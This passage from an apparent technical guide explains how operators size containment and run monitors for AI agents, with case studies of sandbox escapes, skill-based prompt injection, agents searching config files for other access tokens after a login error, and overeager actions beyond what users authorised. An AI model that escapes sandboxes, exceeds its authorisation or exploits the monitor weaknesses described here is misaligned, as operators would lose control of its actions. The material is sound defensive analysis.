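The product in brackets is the expected loss. If the operator uses the worst harm as the loss, the rule is cautious, since many escapes would do less damage. The rule leaves out misuse of access the operator gave deliberately, because stronger isolation hardly changes that risk.

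The rule needs a cap on harm that cannot be undone, because a loss can have a low expected cost and still be one the organisation couldn't survive. A 1% chance of losing $5 million has an expected cost of $50,000, but the loss itself would bankrupt a company with $2 million in the bank. The cap can limit either the probability of the harm or its size, for instance by allowing no agent to permanently delete more than a day's records. If no containment level satisfies the cap, the operator must reduce the agent's reach or not deploy it. Anthropic made this kind of decision about a whole model in April 2026, when it judged the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview too large for release.

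### A worked example

Suppose an operator can choose from three levels of containment for each of two workloads. An escape from one would cost $100,000, and an escape from the other $5 million. All the figures are invented.

| | Light | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly protection cost | $0 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Monthly chance of escape | 1% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Total for a $100,000 loss | $1,000 | $2,200 | $5,050 |
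| Total for a $5 million loss | $50,000 | $12,000 | $7,500 |
| Total for a $100,000 loss if escapes are ten times as likely | $10,000 | $4,000 | $5,500 |

Light containment is cheapest for the $100,000 workload, and strong containment is cheapest for the $5 million one. If the chances of escape are ten times as high as assumed, the same $100,000 workload should move to the middle level.

With the original probabilities, light containment is cheapest for losses below $250,000, the middle level between $250,000 and $2 million, and strong containment above that. An operator therefore only has to decide which of these ranges the loss falls in.

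If strong containment made the $5 million workload miss its service target, the operator would have to use the middle level, raising the total from $7,500 to $12,000 a month. Making strong containment fast enough, for example with a warm pool, would therefore be worthwhile if it cost less than $4,500 a month.

Now suppose the $5 million loss would be permanent and the operator accepts no more than a 1% chance of it in a year. Over twelve months, the chance of at least one escape is about 11.4% under light containment, 2.4% at the middle level and 0.6% under strong containment, so only strong containment meets the limit. If strong containment misses the service target, no level is acceptable, and the operator has to relax the target or remove some of the agent's access.

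### Why the probabilities are poorly known

The overhead of protection in this example is easy to measure, but the escape probabilities are not. Serious escapes should be rare, so an operator's own records contain little evidence about them. If 1,000 similar workloads run for a month without an escape, the operator can be 95% confident only that the monthly chance of escape per workload is below about 0.3%. Supporting the figure of 0.05% would take about 6,000 workload-months without an escape, or 500 workloads running for a year. The operator will probably change models during that year, and it may miss an escape, which would look the same in its records as no escape.

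The chance of an escape also depends on how often attackers try. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, was much more likely to resist a single prompt injection than a series of 100 adaptive attempts. Operators rarely know how many attempts their agents will face in a month. A successful injection also does not always lead to an escape, because the environment may still block the agent's next action.

A layer's good record elsewhere may not apply to the operator's own setup. Anthropic found its hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp filters dependable, but the network proxy it had built itself failed. It had already focused its claude.ai security review on the newer parts it had built around gVisor. Estimating risk from the isolation technology alone would therefore miss the weakest part of many systems.

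Some failures are equally likely at every containment level. If an overly broad egress allowlist adds half a percentage point to each monthly chance in the example, every total for the $5 million workload rises by $25,000. Strong containment is still the cheapest level, but $25,000 of its $32,500 total now comes from the allowlist. Correcting the allowlist would then save far more than any change to the isolation layer.

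An operator can account for some of this uncertainty by using ranges. For example, the true chances of escape might be anywhere from a tenth of the estimates to ten times as high. For the $100,000 workload, light containment could then cost up to $6,000 a month more than the best choice, while the middle level could cost at most $1,920 more. A cautious operator might therefore choose the middle level, even though light containment looks cheapest on the central estimate. For the $5 million workload, strong containment could cost at most $2,250 a month more than the best choice, compared with $72,000 for the middle level. These figures apply if the chances at all three levels rise and fall together. If a kernel flaw makes escape more likely only under light containment, the operator has more reason to choose a stronger level.

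Minimum protections, which stay in place whatever the result of the calculation, help when even the range is a guess. For example, NVIDIA requires limits on network access and file writes, and it suggests a way to apply such limits without constant interruptions. The organisation blocks access to its most critical files, and no user can override that. The agent can read and write freely in its own workspace, except for configuration files. The organisation permits specific outside operations that a task needs and blocks everything else unless a user approves it case by case.

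A minimum level of containment can waste money on harmless workloads, so it should consist mainly of protections that add little overhead. Sandlock's fixed file rules, which added almost no measurable delay in the Redis test, would be a better candidate than a separate virtual machine for every agent.

### Sorting workloads into tiers

An operator with hundreds of workloads can't do a separate calculation for each, but can group workloads with similar likely harm into risk tiers and give each tier a starting level of containment. In the example, the break-even points of $250,000 and $2 million could be the boundaries between three tiers. Any workload that could cause permanent harm above the cap would go straight into the top tier.

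Tiers can also apply to parts of an agent's work. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) argues that full sandboxing may be needlessly slow and expensive for steps such as formatting a summary or reading structured data. Its design gives each agent a role that sets its tools and its isolation, so an agent in the code-execution role always runs in a Docker sandbox. This saves money only if the roles have separate access, because a summarising step that holds the same credentials as the code-execution step has the same blast radius if an attacker takes it over.

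Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, propose a more formal way to assign tiers. MI9 is a framework for supervising agents while they run, and its Agency-Risk Index scores each agent on three dimensions:

- Autonomy covers planning, control over goals, use of tools and other resources, and authority to make decisions.
- Adaptability covers changes of strategy, learning from results, response to new environments, and adjustment to different people or systems.
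- Continuity covers memory, continuing work across sessions, the complexity of the agent's internal state, and the accumulation of knowledge.

Each of the twelve criteria receives a score from 0 to 3. For decision authority, an agent that needs a person's approval for every action scores 0, while one that acts freely and reports afterwards scores 3. The formula converts each dimension's total into a fraction of its 12 possible points and averages the three fractions:

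**index = (autonomy points ÷ 12 + adaptability points ÷ 12 + continuity points ÷ 12) ÷ 3**

This is the same as dividing the total by 36, so the tiers correspond to simple ranges of points.

| Tier | Index | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agency | 0.25 or less | 0–9 |
| Semi-agentic | above 0.25, up to 0.50 | 10–18 |
| Highly capable | above 0.50, up to 0.75 | 19–27 |
| Fully agentic | above 0.75 | 28–36 |

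An agent with 18 points has an index of exactly 0.50 and belongs to the semi-agentic tier. One more point raises the index to 0.53 and moves the agent into the highly capable tier, where it is monitored more often. Two assessors could differ by that point if they disagree over whether the agent's plans include "conditional branching" or only follow a fixed order. Any tiered system has this problem, but an operator can reduce it by having two people score each agent separately and using the higher tier when their results fall on different sides of a boundary.

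Wang and colleagues weight the dimensions equally because each creates a different problem for oversight. But agents with the same total can create different problems. An agent with 12 points for autonomy, none for adaptability and 6 for continuity has the same index as one with the first two scores swapped.

A more serious objection is that the index scores what an agent can do and mostly ignores what it can access. A simple agent that deletes expired customer records every night might score 7 points, which puts it in the lowest tier. It follows a fixed plan, learns nothing and remembers nothing between runs, but it acts without approval on a live database. A research agent that makes its own plans, starts other agents and keeps a long memory might score 27, two tiers higher, even if it works only with public documents in a sandbox, where it can do less damage than the record-deleting agent.

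The objection is not completely fair, because some of the criteria partly reflect reach. An agent that can discover new resources, for example, gets a higher score. MI9 also considers the size of a possible loss and how hard recovery would be, and its example scale treats exposure above $100,000 and permanent harm as high risk. However, MI9 uses these factors to choose a response to a violation, not to set the agent's tier. An operator who used the index alone to set the starting level would leave the record-deleting agent with too little protection until it did something wrong.

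The index is more useful as evidence about the chance of an escape. An agent that plans freely and finds its own tools probably has more ways to reach or cross a boundary than one that follows a fixed script. Estimating the loss requires a separate assessment of reach and reversibility, which IMDA lists alongside autonomy as risk factors. Under separate assessments, the research agent has a higher chance of escape but a small loss, while the record-deleting agent has a lower chance but a large loss.

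### Three products, three starting levels

Anthropic chose different containment designs for three of its products. It compared them on isolation overhead and blast radius, which the expected-loss rule also considers, and on how much each design relies on the user's judgement.

| | claude.ai code execution | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | operating-system sandbox on the user's machine | virtual machine on the user's machine |
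| Isolation overhead | starting a container | low delay | starting a full virtual machine |
| Reliance on the user | none | must understand commands | none |
| What the agent can damage | the server-side container | the local workspace | the workspace the user has shared |

When claude.ai runs code, it has no access to the user's files, and its file system lasts only for the session. The agent can therefore do little harm to the user, but also less useful work. The main danger is to Anthropic's servers and the other customers on them, so claude.ai uses gVisor rather than an ordinary container.

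Claude Code needs the developer's files and command line to be useful. It originally asked for approval to write files, run commands and use the network, which was a reasonable starting level for users who could read commands, as long as they kept reading them. The later sandbox lets the agent write inside the workspace and denies network access by default. Permission prompts then fell by 84%, so a firmer boundary can save users time. A developer who had been answering 100 prompts a day at ten seconds each would save 14 minutes a day. The protection cost of such a sandbox in the expected-loss rule could therefore be negative.

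The figure measures interruptions, so it doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented. Fewer prompts could mean less supervision. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This kind of supervision depends on the user noticing a problem, which Anthropic expects to become harder as agents write more ambitious commands.

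Claude Cowork's typical user is an office worker who may not be able to judge whether a command is safe. Anthropic concluded that when users lack the expertise to judge an exception, administrators should set a boundary that is always on. Cowork therefore uses a virtual machine, even though its agent may handle the same sort of files as Claude Code. An approval step reduces the chance of harm only if the person approving understands the request, so the same agent can need a higher starting level of containment when its users are less able to judge requests.

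Cowork also lets users limit the harm an agent can do without changing the isolation layer. They can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without permission to delete. The no-delete setting is an easy way to reduce permanent harm, though an agent that can write to a file may still be able to overwrite its contents, which are then lost unless the operator keeps earlier versions. Anthropic similarly notes that an agent with read-only access to a database is suitable for far wider use than one that can change live data.

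### Scoring a sandbox layer by layer

The word "sandbox" can describe any of these designs, which makes it hard to compare products or set a minimum level in a policy. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by the developer georgebuilds, proposes a common scale. It gives a strength score from 0 to 4 to each of seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging.

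| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces a limit | unrestricted network access |
| 1 | The agent's program can ignore the limit | a network setting that programs need not follow |
| 2 | Separate software enforces the limit, and the operator can change it | an ordinary container |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the session | a system-call filter |
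| 4 | The agent has nothing to reach, or hardware enforces the separation | a sandbox with no network card, or a microVM |

A second score, from 0 to 3, rates how precise the control is. A switch that turns the network on or off scores 1, an allowlist scores 2, and rules that inspect the content of each request score 3. The two scores are independent. For example, removing the network card gives the highest strength with very little precision.

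A product can score well on one layer and poorly on another. E2B, a cloud service that runs agents in Firecracker microVMs, has a strength of 4 for separation from the host but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can read them. The full scoring rules in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* count data theft as addressed only if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2, so E2B gets partial credit. Adding Warden, a policy tool, raises the credential score to 2 and satisfies the rule. The combined score for each layer is the higher of the two products' scores. This assumes that the products work together without weakening each other, which an operator would have to test.

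Georgebuilds had scored 26 products when publishing the first version, which was still awaiting community review. The evidence behind most of the scores is weak. In *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion article, the chief executive of the software company Coder notes that nearly all the scores rest on documentation rather than hands-on tests. The project does provide a program that tests a sandbox from the inside, but it can't detect monitoring that runs outside the sandbox, and it may mistake some virtual machines for unprotected processes.

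The Coder executive also tried to score the OpenAI test environment whose agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public account had no information about the technology that separated the agents from the host, or about file or resource limits. The network boundary appeared to deserve a 2, which would have satisfied the network part of the rule on data theft, but it failed because of a flaw in the proxy that controlled outside access. The scale rates how a limit is designed to work, so it doesn't account for bugs in the implementation.

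For the same reason, an operator can't put these scores into the expected-loss formula. A layer with a strength of 4 isn't twice as safe as one with a strength of 2, and the scale doesn't measure overhead. The article also points out that the scale has no score for how quickly an alert reaches a person or for what the operator can do after containment fails.

The scale works better for setting minimum levels. The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* checklist requires a strength of 4 for separation from the host when an agent runs untrusted code, which includes generated code. It requires at least 2 for control over actions when no person supervises the agent, and recommends removing the network when the task doesn't need it. Removing an unused network has little downside and prevents a lot of harm. The requirement for untrusted code is harder to justify for every agent, because it depends on whether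 the code is trusted, not on the possible loss. It would rule out gVisor, which scores 3, for the code that claude.ai runs. An operator could reserve that requirement for the top tier.

### When the model changes

The starting level of containment is based on estimates about a particular model in a particular environment. Using their SandboxEscapeBench tests, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues found in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) that escape success depends on both the container's configuration and the model. A newer model saturated the public test set within about two months of the paper's publication.

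An operator therefore needs to reconsider the tier whenever the model changes, even if the container and the agent's permissions stay the same. In the worked example, a model that was ten times as likely to escape would lower the tier boundaries from $250,000 and $2 million to $25,000 and $200,000, so a workload with a possible loss of $300,000 would move from middle to strong containment. A model that resisted prompt injection better could raise the boundaries, but better results on ordinary tasks aren't enough reason to raise them, since a more capable model may also be better at finding ways around a restriction.

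The possible loss often changes at the same time, because operators tend to give better models more access. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and that such access is now routine. Before switching models, an operator should therefore review the agent's access as well as its abilities, and repeat the containment tests with the new model. TechInformed reports that the guidance from the six cyber agencies recommends starting with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks before giving agents more autonomy. A new model in an existing service can likewise start on the lowest-risk workloads. Until the operator has test results, the more dangerous workloads can stay with the old model or move to a stronger level of containment.

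## Deciding when to tighten containment

The operator sets the starting level of containment based on what it expects before the run, but it learns more once the agent is working. The agent may search for credentials it wasn't given, contact an unfamiliar address or keep retrying a blocked action. Any of these could be a reason to tighten containment, but each can also be innocent, and interrupting an innocent agent wastes time and money. The operator needs a way to estimate the chance of harm during a run, and a rule for how high that chance must be before it tightens containment.

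### Signals available during a run

System calls give the most complete record, because they include the actions of every program the agent starts, even one it just wrote. But they are numerous, and they are hard to interpret because reading a file produces the same call whether the user or an attacker wanted the file. Recording the 236,000 file requests of one Airlock run would add about eight seconds if each request took the 35 microseconds that Sandlock's supervisor added to each message.

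Network requests show where data is going and how much is being sent, but encryption hides the content unless a proxy decrypts it. The destination alone can mislead, as when documents left Cowork through Anthropic's own API, which was on its allowlist. Recording requests in the background adds almost no overhead, but holding each connection until it is recorded, as Airlock does, is slower.

Agents make far fewer tool calls than system calls. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) studied security-testing agents that made an average of 49 tool calls per session. The agent's software already handles each call, so most of the overhead comes from judging the calls rather than collecting them. A tool call usually reveals the agent's purpose better than a system call does, but it reveals less when it only runs a script, because the effects then depend on the script's contents.

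The result of a tool call matters too, since it may contain an injected instruction. Anthropic prefers to inspect results before the model reads them, even though this adds delay. If an injected instruction leads the agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

Credential logs show which account acted and on what. The service that accepts a credential usually keeps these logs already, but they are much more useful if each session has its own credential. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The agent was only trying to finish its task, but a hijacked agent might do the same.

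Some actions look harmless until the operator compares them with earlier ones. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that remembers blocked actions to stop an agent from repeating one with a different tool or wording. In a 60-case test, removing this memory raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.7% to 19.3%. Session history takes little space to store, but a model needs more time and money to review a longer history, and some of the text may come from an attacker.

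### Blocking checks and parallel checks

A blocking check holds an action until the check is complete. Its average delay per action is the share of actions it examines multiplied by the time it takes. A 200-millisecond check on 5% of actions adds an average of 10 milliseconds per action, but each checked action waits the full 200 milliseconds. If actions are checked at random, about 64% of tasks with twenty actions will include at least one such wait.

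Fixed rules can be fast enough to check every tool call. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a system that compares each call with a written policy, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted websites. The median decision took 53 milliseconds over 1,000 trials, which would add about one second to a task with twenty calls. In a public contest with a $5,000 bounty, attackers manipulated the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, but none of 879 attempts succeeded under a restrictive one. Uchibeke works for the company behind the system. A policy that stops every attack may also be too strict for ordinary work, and the rules cannot detect misuse of a permitted action.

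A parallel check examines an action while it runs or after it finishes. The agent does not have to wait, but any harm may be done before the check finishes. ClawSentry blocks each tool call until it reaches a decision, then examines the result in parallel. A warning from the parallel check can affect the agent's next action only if the check finishes before that action starts.

It makes sense to hold irreversible actions until they have been checked, and to check reversible ones while they run. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with an automatic classifier, makes a similar distinction. The agent can edit files inside the project without waiting, because version control lets the user review the edits. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project have to wait for the classifier unless a narrow rule already allows them.

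### Sending uncertain actions to slower review

A staged monitor applies cheap rules to every action and sends only the uncertain ones to a slower reviewer. ClawSentry's rules score each action on six kinds of risk:

- Tool danger reflects what the tool is able to do.
- Target sensitivity is high for password files and other protected resources.
- Command danger covers destructive commands and changes of privilege.
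- Session risk rises after recent high-risk actions or unusually rapid calls.
- Trust risk depends on how far the operator trusts the agent and its workspace.
- Injection evidence covers signs of hidden instructions, such as a document that tells the agent to ignore its user.

In the high-security setting, ClawSentry combines the scores as follows:

**base = 0.40 × highest of (tool, target, command) + 0.25 × session + 0.15 × trust**

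**risk score = base × (1 + 0.70 × injection ÷ 3)**

A total of 0.50 counts as medium risk, 1.20 as high and 1.80 as critical. Using only the highest of the tool, target and command scores avoids counting one danger three times, since deleting a system folder would score high on all three. Evidence of injection multiplies the total because a hijacked agent is more dangerous when it is taking a powerful action.

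For example, a shell command whose highest score is 2, with no other risk, has a total of 0.80, which is medium. Ten calls to the same tool within five seconds raise the session score to 2 and the total to 1.30, which is high. Strong evidence of injection, with a score of 3, then raises the total to 2.21, which is critical. In the tests, high-risk actions stopped counting towards the session score after 300 seconds, so a slow attack might not raise that score.

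The total helps decide how much review an action needs but doesn't settle the outcome alone. The rules immediately treat a powerful tool acting on a credential file as critical and normally let the agent read an ordinary workspace file. Uncertain actions go to a language model, which also draws on a library of 25 attack patterns. If doubt remains, a reviewing agent investigates over several steps, using tools that can read files but not change anything. Neither reviewer can overrule a firm finding by the rules.

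In 300 test runs by Wang and colleagues, the rules processed 8,310 events, of which 1,036 (12.5%) went to the language model and 114 (1.4%) to the reviewing agent. They did not report latency or price, because both depend heavily on the model provider. If the rules took 5 milliseconds, the language model one second and the reviewing agent ten seconds, the average delay would be about 267 milliseconds. More than half of that would come from the 1.4% of events that reached the reviewing agent. Because these make up more than 1% of events, the 99th-percentile delay would exceed ten seconds. An operator with a strict latency target would have to make the slow review rarer or run it in parallel.

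The main test used 155 cases of attacks involving skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts for an agent. Attacks on five unprotected agents succeeded in 33.5–49.7% of cases, according to the benchmark's published results, compared with 9.1–15.0% when the agents used ClawSentry. On 58 separate harmless tasks, the protected agents completed 98.7% of the work. Much of the protection comes from reviewing each skill before its first use. Without that review, the attack success rate in the 60-case test rose from 12.7% to 23.7%.

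With two other models as reviewers, the same review also wrongly blocked three or four of 53 harmless skills (5.7–7.5%). The attacks in these tests were not designed to defeat ClawSentry, so an attacker who knew its rules would probably do better.

Simple rules alone do not provide this protection. Wang and colleagues also tested an open-source set of rules that flags dangerous patterns in individual tool calls. Attacks succeeded 57.1% of the time with those rules, 58.3% with no defence and 8.6% with ClawSentry. Uchibeke's rules did much better in the contest, but they list what the agent may do, whereas people writing pattern rules have to anticipate what an attacker will try.

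### The price of judging every call

ScopeJudge tests whether a language model can judge tool calls well enough to block harmful ones before they run. Caldwell and colleagues gave agents 30 security-testing tasks in which the easiest route broke a restriction in the user's request, such as an instruction not to touch a certain machine. They selected 100 of the sessions, containing 4,897 tool calls. Five professional security testers labelled every call, and the majority label counted as correct. By that standard, 7.7% of the calls broke the user's restrictions.

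Eight models then judged the same calls with different amounts of context. Caldwell and colleagues report how many calls each judge flagged and what share of those flags were correct. The false-alarm rates below follow from those two figures.

| Judge | Context, besides the fixed policy | Violations caught | False-alarm rate | Price per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | none | 0% | about 0.1% | $0.79 |
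| Qwen3.6-35B | user's request | 80% | 10.5% | $0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | user's request | 94% | 12.5% | $4.20 |
| GLM-5.2 | request and earlier calls | 87% | 7.2% | $3.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | request and earlier calls | 43% | 2.5% | $4.37 |
| GLM-5.2 | full transcript | 86% | 6.4% | $6.01 |

The user's request was the most useful context for detecting violations. Seven of the eight judges caught almost no violations when given only a fixed policy, because scanning a machine is acceptable in one job and forbidden in another. Giving GLM-5.2 the full transcript as well nearly doubled the price without catching more violations, though it slightly reduced false alarms.

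Caldwell and colleagues recommend giving GLM-5.2 the request and earlier calls when price matters, and giving Opus only the request when a missed violation would be very serious. If Qwen judged every call and Opus reviewed only the 15.9% that Qwen flagged, 1,000 calls would cost about $1.44, roughly a third of the price of Opus alone. However, the pair could catch no more than the 80% of violations that Qwen flags.

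These figures have limits. The testers agreed unanimously on only 88.1% of calls, so some of the judges' errors are debatable. The study ran each combination of model and context once, and nobody tried to deceive the judges. It also doesn't report latency, so an operator would have to measure how long the judge takes before making every call wait for it.

### When an alarm justifies a response

An alarm gives the operator a probability that something harmful is happening. Let *p* be that probability, *h* the harm that would follow if nobody intervened, *e* the share of the harm that a response would prevent, and *c* the cost of the response. The operator pays *c* whether the alarm is true or false. The expected benefit is *p* × *e* × *h*, so the response is worth taking when that exceeds *c*:

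**act when p > c ÷ (e × h)**

If stopping an agent costs $1,000 in lost work and would prevent 99% of a $50,000 loss, the threshold for stopping it is a 2.0% chance that the alarm is real (1,000 ÷ 49,500). The operator should therefore stop the agent even if 97 out of 100 such alarms are false.

The threshold is lower for cheaper responses and higher for slower ones. For the same harm, an equally effective $10 response would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.02%. If half the damage is done before the restriction takes effect, *e* falls to 0.5 and the threshold doubles to 4%. The formula also needs the cap on permanent harm that applies to the starting level.

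ClawSentry's risk score cannot be used directly as *p*, the chance that an action is harmful. A score of 1.20 only means "high" on ClawSentry's own scale. To convert a score into a probability, the operator has to collect many actions with similar scores and find out what share of them were harmful.

### Why most alarms are false

A monitor can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) that the false-alarm rate therefore limits how useful an intrusion detector can be. Axelsson's 2000 journal version illustrates the problem using a medical test. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and the test is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it, because the healthy people who test positive greatly outnumber the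 sick.

Agents create the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a fleet takes one million actions, ten of them harmful. The monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A second check examines every alarm, keeping 95% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones.

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Chance that an action in this group is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
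| All actions | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 8.55 | about 10 | 46% |

An alarm from the monitor alone has a 0.9% chance of being real, below the 2.0% threshold. Stopping the agent for every alarm would cost about $1.01 million and prevent about $446,000 of harm. With the second check, the operator would spend about $18,600 on responses and prevent about $423,000 of harm. The second check reduces total detection from 90% to 85.5%, so roughly one more harmful action would go undetected in every two million actions.

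Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, concludes that Axelsson's warning still applies and that researchers remain unclear about how low a false-alarm rate needs to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a detector for malicious commands produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. The developers still preferred extra false alarms to missed attacks, provided that human analysts could sort through the alerts. This preference is reasonable when a trained team handles a manageable queue, but much less so when the alerts go to a user who wants to get back to work.

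A lower base rate would also make flags less reliable than they were in the ScopeJudge test. About half of GLM-5.2's flags were correct when it had the request and earlier calls, but 7.7% of the calls in that test were violations. If only ten calls in a million were violations, the same judge would catch about nine and raise nearly 72,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 8,000 would be correct.

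### When two checks share their mistakes

The 46% figure assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the monitor's. But the only harmless actions the second check examines are those the monitor has already misclassified, and many of these will be hard for any check to classify correctly. For example, both might classify a build script that deletes hundreds of temporary files as destructive.

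If the second check kept half of the false alarms instead of 1%, an alarm that passed both checks would have only a 1.7% chance of being real, and stopping the agent would again do more harm than it prevented. The second check has to remove at least 59% of the false alarms to bring the chance above 2.0%. An operator should therefore measure the second check's error rate on actions the monitor has already flagged, because a rate measured on ordinary actions will probably be too low.

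Checks that share information can still be worth combining. Claude Code's auto mode first uses a fast classifier that answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. When it flags an action, the same model examines the same information again but reasons before deciding. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the second stage reduced the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share of missed dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms and kept about 89% of the correct flags.

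Both stages read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds tool results and the agent's explanations so that they can't cause the classifier to approve an action it should block. Both stages therefore lack the same evidence. For example, neither can distinguish a job name the agent found in a database from one it made up. A check that used different evidence, such as a network proxy's record of what left the machine, would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

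In the million-action example, auto mode's measured rates would give 8.3 true alarms and about 4,000 false ones. Only 0.2% of alarms would be real, so a $1,000 response would be far too expensive, but any equally effective response costing less than about $100 would be worthwhile. Auto mode usually refuses the action and tells the agent why. Anthropic says a false alarm typically results in one retry.

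### Human approval as a monitor

A person who approves or rejects an agent's actions is also a monitor, with a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Operators often assume human approval is reliable and leave it out of the calculation. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, but this doesn't prove they were careless, because most of the requests were probably safe. Measuring their detection rate requires showing them requests they should reject.

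Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

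Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes could not damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than usual. The figures also cover only dangerous commands, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But the gap is very wide, and it fits Anthropic's observations of normal use, where the approval rate had risen to 97% by August 2026. People do pay more attention to some decisions, as users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions.

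The study also shows that a person can be a weak second check. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

Automatic review makes serious mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier test, auto mode caught about 83% of 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. It missed about nine, but the sample is so small that the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For instance, a request to clean up a set of code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic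 still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

An operator should therefore save human review for a small number of important decisions. In the million-action example, a person who reviewed only the alarms left after the second check would have about 19 to examine, nearly half of them real. Without that check, the reviewer would face about 1,000 alarms, almost all false, and would soon learn to dismiss them.

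### From observing to enforcing

Operators seldom know in advance what a monitor's error rates will be on their own agents, so a new monitor should at first only record its decisions, without interrupting anything. It can later alert a person, and finally restrict the agent automatically. Operators should write down beforehand the test a monitor must pass before each of these changes, or they may make the change because of pressure to finish the rollout.

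In observe-only mode, the operator compares the monitor's decisions with what happened. Normal traffic shows how often the monitor raises false alarms, but probably contains too few harmful actions to measure detection. To measure it, the operator can stage attempts in a test environment, such as a request to send a fake credential to an outside address. If the monitor catches 180 of 200 staged attempts, its true detection rate on attempts of that kind is probably between about 85% and 93%.

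The people who tune the monitor should see only some of the staged attempts. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, shared one set of successful attacks with Anthropic and kept another secret. After Anthropic used the shared set to improve auto mode, auto mode caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If Apollo had retested only the shared attacks, Anthropic could not have known whether the improvement applied to others.

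A deployment can move from observing to alerting once the monitor receives all the actions it is supposed to check, detects the required share of staged escape attempts, and produces no more alarms than the reviewers can examine. If a fleet takes 100,000 actions a day and its reviewers can properly examine 50 alarms a day, the monitor can flag at most 0.05% of actions.

In alerting mode, the agent continues unless a person intervenes, while reviewers investigate each alarm and record whether it was real. The operator can use these records to judge whether automatic restriction would do more good than harm. If there are enough real alarms, *p* is their share of all alarms. If there are few or none, the operator can estimate *p* from the detection rate in staged attempts, the false-alarm rate in normal traffic and a cautious estimate of how often harmful actions occur.

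With ten harmful actions in a million, 90% detection and a 2.0% threshold, the false-alarm rate has to be below about 0.044%. The monitor in the earlier example, with a rate of 0.1%, would fail. A monitor that raised 30 false alarms in 100,000 harmless actions would pass, because the operator could be 95% confident that its true rate was below about 0.041%. That confidence assumes the alarms are unrelated, so if one unusual project caused most of them, the operator needs evidence from more projects. The estimate of ten in a million is the weakest part of the calculation. If the true figure were five, the false-alarm limit would halve.

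An operator can move a monitor from alerting to enforcing a particular response if, even on cautious estimates, the chance that an alarm is real exceeds *c* ÷ (*e* × *h*) for that response, the added delay stays within the service-level objective, and the agents still complete the required share of harmless tasks. A monitor may pass this test for a less disruptive response, such as refusing one action, but fail it for a more disruptive one, such as ending the session. The operator can then enforce only the less disruptive response and keep alerting a person about the rest.

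Enforcement makes some errors harder to measure, because the operator can't observe whether a blocked action would have caused harm. The operator should therefore keep reviewing a sample of blocked and allowed actions and regularly repeat the staged attempts. A new model, tool or type of task can change both the base rate and the monitor's errors, so the operator should then repeat both tests on the changed workload. If the monitor fails the second test, it should return to alerting while the starting level of containment stays in force.

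## Choosing a response that fits the risk

Stopping the agent is only one way to react to an alarm. To choose well, the operator needs to know which harmful actions each response would stop, what work it would interrupt, whether the operator can apply it while the container is running, and how much harm it would prevent relative to the disruption and slowdown it would cause.

### The range of responses

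| Response | What it stops | What it interrupts | How fast it acts | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record more | nothing directly, but reviewers can spot harm sooner | very little | from the next action | return to normal logging |
| Slow the workload | rapid, repeated harm | every step takes longer | almost at once | restore the normal limits |
| Require approval | any action the reviewer rejects | the agent waits for a person | from the next checked action | end the requirement |
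| Make tools read-only | changes made through those tools | tasks that need to write | from the next tool call | restore write access |
| Revoke credentials | further use of those accounts | all work that relies on them | at once, or when the credential expires | issue new credentials |
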